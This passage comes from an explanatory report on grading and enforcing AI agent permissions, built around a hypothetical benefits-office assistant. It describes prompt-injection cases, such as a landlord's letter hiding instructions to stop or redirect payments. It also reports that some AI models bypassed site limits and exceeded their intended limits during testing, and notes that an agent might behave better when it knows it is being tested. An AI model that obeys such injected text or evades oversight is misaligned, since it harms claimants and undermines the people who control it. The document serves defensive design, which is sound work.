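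With Ayzenberg's reply, the rule still holds, but someone has to decide which systems matter. A benefits office could wrongly treat its appointment calendar as harmless. If an attacker's message makes the assistant move an interview, the claimant may miss it and lose her payments.

The rule also relies on human approval for agents that need all three properties, but people approve dangerous requests too readily. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. It also says that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, and that developers still need to apply least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs.

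Developers have good reason to limit what a manipulated agent could do, rather than keep all three properties and rely on filtering out malicious text. According to Willison, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that broke 12 published defences, most of them with a success rate above 90%. Developers had reported rates near zero for most of these defences.

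Dangerous combinations can also arise from parts that look harmless. The mathematical paper *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability alone may reach it together, when the capability has several preconditions and each agent supplies some of them. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in a public registry of add-ons for AI agents. Of 1,520 add-ons, 651 passed individual inspection. The researchers then checked all 211,575 pairs of these add-ons. In about 22% of the pairs, the two add-ons together had a combination of abilities on the researchers' forbidden list, such as reading files and sending data out.

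After people checked a sample of 200 of those warnings, the researchers estimated that about 18% were real risks. That still leaves thousands of risky pairs in one registry, and an inspector who looks at add-ons one at a time would miss them all.

Willison's trifecta and Meta's rule cover data access and action autonomy. Like OWASP's account of excessive agency, they leave out decision-making power.

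### The EU AI Act: grading by purpose

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by purpose. The top tier is banned practices, such as social scoring. The next tier, high-risk systems, includes safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems for purposes listed in an annex, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and public benefits. Chatbots and tools that generate fake images mainly have to make clear that AI is involved. Most other software, such as spam filters, has no special duties under these tiers. The general-purpose models used in many products have separate rules.

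Providers classify their own systems by checking these lists. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market.

The annex covers both assessing people's eligibility for public benefits and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. The benefits assistant is therefore normally high-risk whether it recommends refusals or stops payments itself, so the office can't determine from the tier how much it may safely delegate.

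The Act does consider a system's influence in one exception. A system with a listed purpose can avoid the high-risk tier if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. But a system that profiles people, as the benefits assistant probably does, can't use the exception.

### Canada: grading by questionnaire

Canada's federal government grades the systems that its departments use for administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to assess a system before putting it into production and to publish the result. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by having an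 officer sign off on each decision.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Staff fill it in, and each answer earns points. If the safeguard answers earn at least 80% of their maximum, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The risk score, as a share of its maximum, then gives an impact level from 1 to 4, each covering a quarter of the scale.

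The levels run from 1, for decisions with small, brief and reversible effects, to 4, for decisions with very large, irreversible effects. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels 1 and 2, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. Independent experts must review any system above level 1, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

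The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage employment insurance work list a score of 30 for risk and 29 for safeguards. The safeguards score did not reduce the risk score, but 30 points was low enough for level 1, so the department needed neither peer review nor a notice to claimants. Officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about the file, which helps only claimants who suspect that something is wrong.

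### ExxonMobil: grading by permitted autonomy

Zheng and colleagues, whose scheme for ExxonMobil separates what an agent can do from what the company allows, define five levels of permission.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | One bounded task each time someone calls it | Carry out the work, using the agent as a tool |
| A2 | Give advice | Decide, and carry out every action |
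| A3 | Carry out work with several steps | Approve actions, unless the agent can undo them or the company can limit the damage |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, including through irreversible actions | Set the goal and constraints, and handle exceptions |
| A5 | Make and carry out decisions across an organisation | Write the policies |

Reviewers follow a flowchart. They start at the level that matches the agent's capability rating (C1 to C5), so a C4 agent starts at A4, and use the company's existing risk questionnaires to decide whether the risk is acceptable at that level. If it isn't, they consider lower levels, down to A1. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to end up between A1 and A3.

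One system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil and gas field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks (C3), but the company allows it only to advise (A2). Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and engineers can't undo installing the wrong equipment deep in a well.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a mistake at A2 is only a flawed recommendation, which a person can catch. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that people will reliably do so. The A scale would also rank an adviser near the bottom even if everyone followed its advice.

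### AI-GRACE and Singapore: describing the permissions

A single level leaves out most of what an operator needs to know, such as how much money an agent may spend. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) therefore proposes a written "operating envelope" for each use of an agent. The envelope lists which actions the agent may take, which it may not and which need approval. It also specifies accounts, data, tools, spending limits and an end date, as well as when the agent must ask a person and when the organisation will withdraw the agent's authority.

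A level from 0 to 4 summarises the envelope. At level 0 the agent only presents information, at 1 it recommends, and at 2 a person approves each consequential action. At 3 it carries out a defined class of actions without individual approval, and at 4 it coordinates broader tasks under supervision. If the level and the envelope seem to differ, the envelope takes precedence. An accountable person in the organisation grants the authority, and a risk score does not determine the level automatically.

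In a fictional example from Cuneo and colleagues, a bank's AI assistant explains bills and arranges payments at level 2. It may read the client's accounts without asking, but the client must approve each payment in the bank's own interface. Each approval covers one payee, amount and date. If the payee changes afterwards, the payment software must reject the transaction. Cuneo and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether their method leads to better decisions.

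Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents is voluntary and leaves the judgement to each organisation instead of setting numbered levels. It recommends that organisations consider how sensitive an agent's data is, which outside systems it can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how independently it works. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that the US standards agency, NIST, started an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, but that no binding standard existed when the paper appeared that May.

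### The delegation envelope

An office that wants an agent to stay within an envelope must also say what the agent should do when it isn't sure whether an action falls inside. Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose a rule for this in *Toward a Science of Intent*. They observe that institutions often delegate by approving rules rather than individual actions. For example, a manager may let staff rebook flights if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the extra cost is at most $200.

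Under their rule, an agent may take an action *a* on its own if

Pr[σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) | *h*, *K*] ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

An agent has to ask a person or leave an action *a* alone if the probability that the action meets four conditions is below a threshold. The action must match what people asked for (σ), rest on evidence the agent may use (ε), follow a permitted procedure (π) and be within the agent's authority (ι). The probability is that of all four holding together, given the written rules *K* and what has happened so far, *h*. The function α sets the threshold from the action's severity, *R*(*a*), and the threshold never falls as severity rises.

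Armesto and Kolb give no figures, so suppose the benefits assistant thinks that a claimant has undeclared income. It estimates a 99% chance that the office wants it to act in such a case, 97% that the payslips are current and admissible, 98% that it has followed the procedure, and 99% that it has the authority. If the four are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.932

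To keep the example simple, the same 93.2% applies to three possible actions, with invented thresholds.

| Action | Severity | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter for the caseworker | 1 | 70% | The assistant goes ahead |
| Ask the claimant for a newer payslip | 2 | 90% | The assistant goes ahead |
| Stop her payments | 4 | 99% | The assistant asks a caseworker |

Each condition was at least 97% likely, but small doubts add up. Whether or not the conditions are independent, the joint probability must lie between 93% (100% minus all four doubts) and 97% (the least certain condition). That is below the required 99%, so the assistant can't stop the payments on its own. Four equally likely, independent conditions would each need to be about 99.75% likely to reach 99% together.

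This method is weak if a language model estimates the probabilities, because an overconfident model will grant itself permission when it shouldn't. The office could test for this by comparing past estimates with caseworkers' findings, but it would need many cases to tell 99% from 97%. A fixed rule like the $200 limit avoids the problem but can't cover every situation.

Armesto and Kolb present a framework but no new experiments, and both are executives at a company that develops related software. They warn that a harmful policy can authorise harmful actions. For example, an agent whose envelope followed the Robodebt policy could have sent the same false demands.

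### Grading the benefits assistant

The benefits office could grade its assistant on three scales, each from 1 to 4. The scale for decision-making power uses the four degrees from informing to making the final decision.

| Grade | Data access | Decision-making power | Action autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claimant's form and payslips | Informs the caseworker | Prepares drafts |
| 2 | Also basic facts from other offices, such as her yearly income | Recommends an outcome | Acts after a person approves each action |
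| 3 | Also sensitive records, such as medical letters and bank transactions | Decides unless a caseworker overrules it | Acts alone within fixed limits |
| 4 | Anything it can reach, about anyone | Decides finally | Acts alone without fixed limits |

Suppose the assistant reads complete case files, including doctors' letters, and recommends outcomes, while a clerk approves each payment or stop. Its profile is 3 for data access, 2 for decision-making power and 2 for action autonomy, or 3-2-2 for short.

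The office then considers letting the assistant stop payments. If the assistant stops them only after a caseworker has signed the refusal, the profile becomes 3-2-3, because a person still judges the claim. If it stops payments on its own finding and a caseworker reviews the finding later, the profile becomes 3-3-3. In that case, the one new permission raises decision-making power as well as action autonomy, because the claimant loses her income unless someone intervenes.

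The 3-3-3 version also has all three properties in Meta's rule. Case files contain letters from landlords, and a landlord who wants a tenant out could hide an instruction in a letter for the assistant to record undeclared income. In the original version, this would produce a false recommendation that a caseworker might notice, but in the 3-3-3 version it could stop the tenant's rent money the same day.

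These grades concern payments. The office should record a separate grade for action autonomy for each other kind of action, such as sending reminders.

### Adding grades, taking the highest, or forbidding combinations

An office with several systems will want an overall result for each, to see which ones need closer review. It could add up the grades, take the highest one, or forbid certain combinations. The table applies all three methods to four versions of the assistant. The forbidden combination is a grade of 3 or more on all three criteria.

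| Version | Profile | Sum | Highest grade | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends, and a clerk approves payments and stops | 3-2-2 | 7 | 3 | No |
| Stops payments on its own finding | 3-3-3 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| Issues a final verdict based on the form alone | 1-4-1 | 6 | 4 | No |
| Searches every available record, but only informs | 4-1-1 | 6 | 4 | No |

The sum rises when the assistant gains the power to stop payments. But it ranks a system whose verdict nobody can reopen below one that only recommends, because low grades elsewhere offset the 4. Canada's questionnaire also adds up many answers, so one very serious answer may not raise the level. But departments can apply it to very different systems without foreseeing every danger.

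Using the highest grade as the overall grade flags the final verdict and the unlimited search. But the overall grade stays at 3 when a system goes from 3-2-2 to 3-3-3, the change that could make a claimant lose her home. The EU AI Act is roughly similar, since one high-risk purpose is enough to put a system in the high-risk tier.

A forbidden combination catches that change, but only because someone anticipated it. Wang and colleagues used ten forbidden patterns and could not detect dangers outside them. If a list is too broad, most of its warnings will be false, and reviewers will learn to ignore them.

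The most sensible approach is to set a maximum grade for each criterion and forbid a short list of combinations. In the benefits office, a maximum of 3 would rule out the final verdict and the unlimited search, and a forbidden combination would rule out the assistant that stops payments based on its own finding. The sum of the grades could still help the office decide which of the remaining systems to review first.

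Under the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), assessors also grade fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection separately before judging the application as a whole.

### How grades can mislead

A numerical grade summarizes people's opinions, though it can look like a measurement. A medical letter gets a 3 because people chose criteria that give it that score. Canada has revised both its criteria and its scoring method over the years, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, so the same system might have received a different score at another time.

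A 2024 copy of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's instructions also told staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they didn't know an answer. This is cautious for safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a protection it can't confirm. It isn't cautious for risks, because a department that hasn't found out whom its system might harm gets a lower score than one that has found out and reported the harm.

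Defenders can reply that the score only has to sort systems into groups that need different procedures, and that level 3 doesn't mean three times as dangerous as level 1. This defence is fair as long as systems close to a boundary get a closer look and nobody treats the score as proof of safety.

The decision to accept a grade can also go out of date when the supplier changes the model. Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models the same add-ons and the same harmful request. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to carry it out in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped partway and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. The model therefore determined whether an agent did what its permissions allowed. After an upgrade, the assistant may still be a 3-2-2, but the office's reasons for accepting that grade may no longer hold.

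The Canadian directive requires a department to review its assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, but a supplier's routine model update might not seem to count. Cuneo and colleagues explicitly list a new model as a reason to reassess, along with new data, tools, costs or legal duties. An office could also guard against unnoticed updates by giving each grade an expiry date, after which the assistant goes back to asking for approval until somebody renews the grade.

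A supplier might get round the limits by splitting one system into several with lower grades. For example, one program could read the case files and produce a warning (3-1-1), another could turn warnings into refusals (1-3-1), and a third could stop payments after a refusal (1-1-3). None of them breaks the rule against 3-3-3, but together they have the same effect on the claimant as the forbidden system.

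When one program's output triggers another's action, the programs should be graded as one system. Zheng and colleagues rate capability this way. In their data-engineering system, each specialised agent rates C3, but the whole system rates C4 because it can find a fault, diagnose it and start the repair. Armesto and Kolb add a condition on whole sequences of actions. For example, a company may allow the same employee to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for one payment.

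Grading permissions is harder when linked programs belong to different organisations and no organisation knows the whole arrangement. Graders could borrow the test from the SCHUFA ruling and ask how far one organisation's output determines what another does.

### The cost of withholding a useful system

Low permission grades can also harm people. If a clerk must approve every payment, a family may wait three weeks for money that the assistant could have sent the same day. Meta admits that some of the most sought-after uses of agents, such as work that runs in the background, don't fit its rule well because a person's approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Armesto and Kolb therefore propose measuring both how often an agent acts without authority and how often it asks for permission it already has. Measuring only the first error would give a perfect score to an agent that always asks,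 even though it would be nearly useless.

The office can reduce this drawback by giving different grades to different actions. It might let the assistant start payments of up to €500 without approval when an applicant meets a simple income rule, but require approval before it stops any payment. Claimants would still face some risk, because the office may later demand mistaken payments back, but a low limit keeps those debts small.

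Zheng and colleagues describe a gradual approach, in which an organisation starts an agent at A2, moves it to A3 as it gains confidence and better ways to undo mistakes, and moves it back if conditions change. This is better than a permanent refusal, but it depends on what counts as a good record. Cuneo and colleagues warn that an absence of incidents is informative only if the organisation would have detected them. Few claimants appeal, and tired reviewers miss most errors, so a year without complaints would not show that the benefits assistant should get a higher grade. The office would first need to check a sample of the assistant's decisions thoroughly.

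## How permissions are enforced in software

The benefits office may grade its assistant 3-2-2 in a policy document, but software has to enforce that grade. A program between the assistant and the office's bank account must check each request and reject any that exceeds what the grade allows.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

Suppose the office puts the sentence "Never stop a payment without a caseworker's signature" at the top of the assistant's instructions. Developers train models to give such instructions extra weight, so the assistant will usually comply. But if it fails to comply in one case in 1,000, an office with 10,000 cases a month will stop about ten payments without a signature.

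Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a language model instructed to work as a research analyst. If its tools can reach a broker, it can still write a valid order for shares and request its execution. Instructions influence what the model proposes, but they don't set an enforceable boundary. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, likewise conclude that instructions alone can't reliably prevent prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools.

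Offices back up their instructions to staff with other controls. Shajari notes that an employee may hold a right and still not use it because of professional judgement, supervision or the fear of dismissal. Software can reproduce some of these controls, for example by requiring a second person's approval to enforce the rule that nobody approves their own payments. It has no equivalent for the fear of dismissal, so an agent with a trusted employee's rights is less constrained than the employee.

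The limit on what an AI assistant may do belongs in the system that holds the money or the files. If the payment software accepts a stop order only with a valid signature, it will reject an unsigned request even if the assistant has been manipulated by a landlord's letter. Instructions to the assistant are still useful for things no program can easily check, such as a polite tone, and they reduce the number of requests the payment software has to reject.

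Security engineers call the component that decides whether to allow a request the policy decision point, and the component that carries out the decision the policy enforcement point. These components protect an office's payments only if every way of making a payment goes through an enforcement point. If an AI assistant can also write directly to the payment database, it can bypass any check in the payment software.

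### One request from start to finish

Suppose a caseworker, Ms Weber, has approved a claim and asks the assistant to pay the claimant €420 in arrears. In a well-designed system, the request goes through seven steps.

1. The assistant proves its identity with a cryptographic key of its own, so that the office's systems can distinguish it from Ms Weber and from other programs.
2. The systems look up the delegation, which is a record that Ms Weber has authorised the assistant to act for her on this claim until the end of the day.
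3. An authorisation server issues a credential, a small signed file that other programs can verify. It covers one payment of up to €420 to this claimant and expires after ten minutes. The program that runs the assistant's tools keeps the credential, so the language model never receives it and can't leak it.
4. The assistant requests the payment. The payment software checks the credential, Ms Weber's own right to approve payments on this claim, and whether the payee and amount match what she approved.
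5. The payment software sends the money.
6. It adds an entry to a log that the assistant can't edit, recording the assistant, Ms Weber, the claim, the amount and the rule that allowed the payment.
7. The credential expires. If Ms Weber withdraws the delegation sooner or moves to another department, the systems reject any further request that depends on it.

The credential needs to name the payee as well as the claim and the amount. A landlord's letter might contain a hidden instruction to send the arrears to the landlord's account. The check in step 4 would catch this because the landlord is not the payee named in the credential. If the credential named only the claim and the amount, the landlord might receive the money, and the payment would be logged as properly authorised.

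The timing of permission checks also matters, because payment systems often collect transfers and send them overnight. If Ms Weber discovers a mistake at 6 pm and withdraws her approval, a check made that afternoon is out of date when the transfer is sent. Shajari therefore wants a check immediately before the action takes effect. But once an outside bank has accepted the transfer, revoking the assistant's permission doesn't bring the money back.

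### Least privilege and the user's own rights

The rule of least privilege is much older than AI agents. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among their design principles for computer security in 1975. Offices apply it to staff through several kinds of access control.

| Kind | What a right depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | The person's job | Caseworkers may read claim files |
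| Attribute-based | Features of the person, the file and the situation | Caseworkers may read files from their own district on an office computer |
| Relationship-based | Links between people, programs and files | A caseworker may read the files of claims assigned to her |

Role-based permissions suit people whose work changes slowly, but they are too coarse for an AI agent. A caseworker may need access to thousands of files over a year, while an agent assisting the caseworker needs one file for a few minutes. Attribute-based rules can be narrower because they can include the time or purpose of a request.

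The simplest way to set up an assistant is to let it log in as its user, with all her rights, but this creates several problems. Ms Weber might be allowed to open 5,000 files, which the office can tolerate partly because she reads only about 20 a day. An assistant with the same rights could copy all 5,000 in a morning. It also reads letters from strangers, any of which might contain an attack. And if it uses her login, the log will record everything it does under her name.

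Giving the assistant a powerful account of its own can be just as bad, because a trainee who may not open her colleagues' files could ask the assistant what is in them. The assistant should therefore be able to do something only if its user may do it herself, she has delegated it to the assistant, and the office permits the assistant to do it.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps an agent will take. If the office grants too little access, the assistant will keep asking for more, and evidence on approval fatigue suggests that staff will soon approve requests without reading them. Ibrahim and Li suggest limiting the files and accounts an agent can reach, which are easier to list than the actions it might attempt.

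### A model built on chains of delegation

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei in Germany, designed their model for agents that pass work to other agents. Many developers handle delegation with OAuth, the standard that lets someone connect a calendar app to an email account without giving the app the password. OAuth records the user's consent in a token whose contents stay fixed until it expires. If one agent hands part of a job to a second, and the second hands part of that to a third, the developer has to nest tokens inside one another.

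Their alternative stores each delegation as a link in a graph, which the software checks at every request. They distinguish six types of delegation, illustrated here with the benefits office.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Full | The assistant may do anything Ms Weber may do |
| Scoped | It may read the payslips on one claim |
| Conditional | It may read them only from inside the office network |
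| Depth-bounded | It may pass the task to one other agent, which may not pass it on |
| Temporal | It may read them until 5 pm |
| Group | It may act only if two caseworkers have agreed |

An agent *a* can view a file *f* only if there is a person *u* for whom all three of these conditions hold:

mayView(*u*, *f*) ∧ (*u* ⇝ *a*) ∧ inScope(*a*, *f*)

In Ibrahim and Li's system, an agent can view a file only if an unbroken chain of valid delegations links the agent to a person who has the right to view it, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the file belongs. If a delegation expires or an administrator ends the session, the next request fails. Ibrahim and Li prove that the system never grants an agent access without such a person, and that adding it leaves people's existing rights unchanged, so an office could install it on top of its current rules.

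One example shows how the model limits prompt injection. A developer, Alice, delegates a task to a planning agent, which gives one agent the right to read design documents and another the right to change code. One document contains a hidden instruction to deploy the code. The instruction may influence the reading agent, but the system rejects that agent's attempt to deploy the code because nobody gave the agent any rights over it.

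This protection is incomplete because the reading agent could pass a misleading summary to the planner, which might then request the change from the coding agent. Every link in the chain would be valid, so the check would allow the change.

The published rule also has a gap when several people share an agent. It requires that someone with the right to view a file has delegated to the agent, but that person need not be the one the agent is currently working for. Suppose Ms Weber and a trainee in the same department use the same assistant, and only Ms Weber may open a certain file. When the trainee asks for the file, Ms Weber's delegation satisfies the rule. Giving each user's assistant a separate identity would close the gap.

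Ibrahim and Li measured how much their checks slow a system down. They generated artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 stored relations, and ran 1,000 operations in each of 13 set-ups. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every set-up. On average, checks took 1.01 to 2.20 times as long as they did without the delegation layer. The increase was largest in the big datasets, where a few checks became much slower. The median time to record a new delegation was between 4.5 and 9.4 milliseconds.

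At that speed, no claimant would notice the delay. However, the benchmark measured only speed and memory use and did not test real agents under attack. The evidence that the limits hold is the proof, which assumes that the stored links are correct and that every request goes through the check.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

In the delegation model, an agent keeps its rights until somebody withdraws them or a condition fails. Shajari adds that the justification for those rights can disappear while the agent, its user and its credentials all stay the same. For example, a trading agent may have passed its tests in calm markets before prices begin to swing wildly. The test results are still genuine, but they no longer apply to its situation.

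The scheme therefore separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies now. Shajari calculates an agent's current authority as

*A*(*t*) = *F*(*A*max, *X*, *E*\*, *C*, *P*), with *A*(*t*) ⪯ *A*max

Here *A*max is the most that the responsible person has authorised, and *X* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. *E*\* is the valid and applicable evidence, *C* is the set of claims it supports, such as "this model has passed its tests", and *P* is the organisation's policy. The symbol ⪯ means that current authority may not be more permissive than the maximum in any respect. Authority can shrink and recover within that maximum, but the agent can't raise the maximum.

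Whenever an agent's authority changes, the system increases a version number, and each approved action carries the number that was current at approval. If the numbers don't match just before the action takes effect, the system rejects it and the agent has to request approval again. In the benefits office, this would block an approved payment that was waiting overnight when the assistant's spending limit fell.

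Shajari tested a prototype with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The scheme grades the agent's independence in levels. Their labels resemble ExxonMobil's but have different meanings. At A3, the agent can place live orders itself within set limits. At A1, it can analyse and propose orders, but someone else has to place them.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent requests a kind of trade that nobody authorised | The system rejects it before it reaches the broker |
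| The market moves outside the conditions of the agent's tests, then returns | Authority falls from A3 to A1 and the order limit from $10,000 to $1,000, with no live trading; the earlier authority then returns |
| The same change occurs under two policies | The cautious policy gives A1 and $1,000 without live trading; the tolerant one gives A3 and $5,000 with it |
| Someone changes the colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing changes |
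| The agent presents an order approved before its authority fell | The system rejects it, and the broker receives nothing |

These were scripted tests of one prototype, run by its only developer. They confirm that the program follows its design, but they don't show that cutting authority would prevent losses. The two policies also set very different limits given identical evidence, so someone still has to choose how much risk is acceptable.

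The scheme also depends on detecting changes. If no monitor reports that the market has changed, the version number stays the same and the agent keeps its old authority. Shajari adds that an agent that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test. It would then get too much authority, even though the evidence is genuine and recent.

For the benefits office, the most useful feature of the prototype is how it handles a new model. Replacing the model made the old test results inapplicable and reduced the agent's authority. With such a system, the office would not have to remember to reassess the assistant after an update, because the assistant would return to a lower grade until staff had tested the new version.

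### Standards for agent identity

An office that buys its assistant, payment software and file system from three suppliers needs those suppliers to agree on what an agent's identity and credentials look like. The most prominent attempt to organise such agreement in 2026 came from NIST, the US standards agency. Its February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents and names six candidates.

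| Task | Candidate standard |
|---|---|
| Connecting agents to tools and data | Model Context Protocol, which relies on OAuth for authorisation |
| Giving programs a cryptographic identity | SPIFFE |
| Confirming who a user or agent is | OpenID Connect |
| Delegating limited access | OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 |
| Creating, updating and withdrawing identities across systems | SCIM |
| Deciding on requests by rules about users, objects and their attributes | Next Generation Access Control |

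Together these six cover most of the seven steps in Ms Weber's payment, but none is a standard for logging. Booth and colleagues do include logging among the project's areas of interest, and ask how an agent could record its actions and intentions so that nobody can secretly alter the record. Actions are easier to record than intentions, because an agent's account of its intentions is generated text, which may not reflect what produced the action.

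The draft leaves most of its questions open, including how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions are hard to predict and how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action. It starts with agents inside a single organisation, where control is greatest, and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources for now. A claimant's own AI assistant, contacting the benefits office on her behalf, would therefore fall outside the project.

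The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session on NIST's next steps. NIST plans to produce a voluntary practice guide with worked examples.

Other groups are working on parts of the same problem. Shajari lists a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, on agent authentication and authorisation, and work at the OpenID Foundation on a common format for exchanges between decision points and enforcement points. Such drafts can change substantially or disappear, so an office buying an assistant in 2026 can't yet rely on different suppliers' systems to interpret a delegation the same way.

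### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their models had exceeded intended limits during development, testing or internal use. Anthropic responded mainly by changing what its models could access.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that teams Anthropic had reassigned had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work.

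In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, the company also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped them, and updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, the updated tools blocked all the reported cases. This is limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew about those cases and future ones may differ.

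Anthropic is also removing or repairing training tasks that reward a model for getting around restrictions on its tools, and is extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. But it says such training may not be enough without restricted access and continuous monitoring.

Even a complete log of an AI system's actions is of little use until someone reads it. Anthropic found one of the disclosed actions on 28 September, more than two months after it happened, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic is now reviewing transcripts from its evaluations, training and internal use.

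In September, according to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic were also taking measures such as releasing models first to selected partners, slowing some releases and pausing some training, though neither was stopping work altogether. A pause gives a company time to repair its controls, but it doesn't limit what a model can access once work resumes.

Cutting off internet access makes sense for a laboratory, which can run many tests offline. A benefits assistant has to send letters and payments, so the benefits office needs narrower controls, such as a rule that the assistant can write only to addresses already on the claimant's file.

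### What software enforces well and badly

Software is good at enforcing limits on reading and acting because both involve a definite event, such as opening a medical letter or sending a payment order to the bank. A program can check the request at that moment, and the office can test the check by having someone request a forbidden file. Software has less control over the content of a permitted action. A rule that lets the assistant write to claimants doesn't ensure that its letters are true.

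Decision-making power has no comparable event for software to check. The payment software can require Ms Weber's signature and refuse it until she has opened the documents, but it can't determine whether she would have reached the same conclusion without the assistant's recommendation. Booth and colleagues ask how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its actions. A good answer would establish who approved a refusal, but not whether that person had considered the claim.

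Inference from permitted data is just as hard to control, because access checks restrict which files an assistant can open, not what it concludes from them. The assistant may be allowed to open both a bank statement and a calendar that together reveal an illness. Booth and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the agent's user may see the result.

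Their proposal to track the sources of an agent's data would help in some cases. Once the assistant has opened a medical letter, the software could label everything it writes afterwards as health information and block it from going to the landlord, without needing to understand the text. But the label would also block a harmless note saying the rent will arrive on Friday. The office could avoid this by having the assistant write to landlords in a separate session without access to medical files.

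Labels do not stop the assistant from drawing an inference from the files in a claim and using it in that same claim. The assistant might read about a claimant's depression, conclude that she is unreliable and recommend a refusal, giving unclear income as the reason. It would have opened only permitted files and sent nothing outside the office. To find such cases, the office would have to rerun a sample of claims without the medical letters and see which recommendations change.

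## Who sets the permissions and who enforces them in law

Software will enforce whatever limits the benefits office writes into it, including bad ones. Someone needs the authority to choose those limits, and someone outside the office needs the power to step in if the office chooses badly or breaks its own rules.

### Who may set the limits

Users know their own tasks and can stop using a tool at any time, so they can judge well what an assistant may do with their chores, but less well what it may do with messages that other people sent them. Leaving permissions to users would also let Ms Weber decide without giving the claimant a say.

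The organisation that deploys a system knows the work, controls the payment software and is legally responsible for the results. But it also saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim. It can consult claimants through an advisory council, but it may not follow their advice. MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025) describes an advisory council that included benefits recipients and opposed a system for flagging suspicious welfare applications. Amsterdam still tested the system on real applications, and dropped it after the test showed bias.

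A developer can build a limit into a model or its terms of use, and the limit then applies to every customer. The developer may also notice patterns of misuse that no single office could see. But it is unelected, usually profits from wider use, and has no contract with claimants.

Regulators can compare companies, demand documents and update their guidance faster than a parliament can pass a law. Even people who never use a system can complain to a regulator about it. But regulators depend on the staff, money and powers that politicians give them.

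A legislature answers to voters whether or not they use the AI system, and it can create rights that courts enforce, but it is slow. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how American states make AI policy, concludes that statutes last, while governments can write and withdraw administrative rules quickly. For example, a 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to notify people about AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both duties but kept human oversight and appeals.

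In a citizens' panel, randomly chosen residents hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. This answers the objection that poll respondents know too little, but whoever convenes the panel usually chooses the question and may ignore the recommendations. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. The participants could not make Anthropic use those rules in its products.

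Official advisory bodies can leave out the people with the most at stake. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. One said the council had no community voices or activists, and another heard more from suppliers than from constituents.

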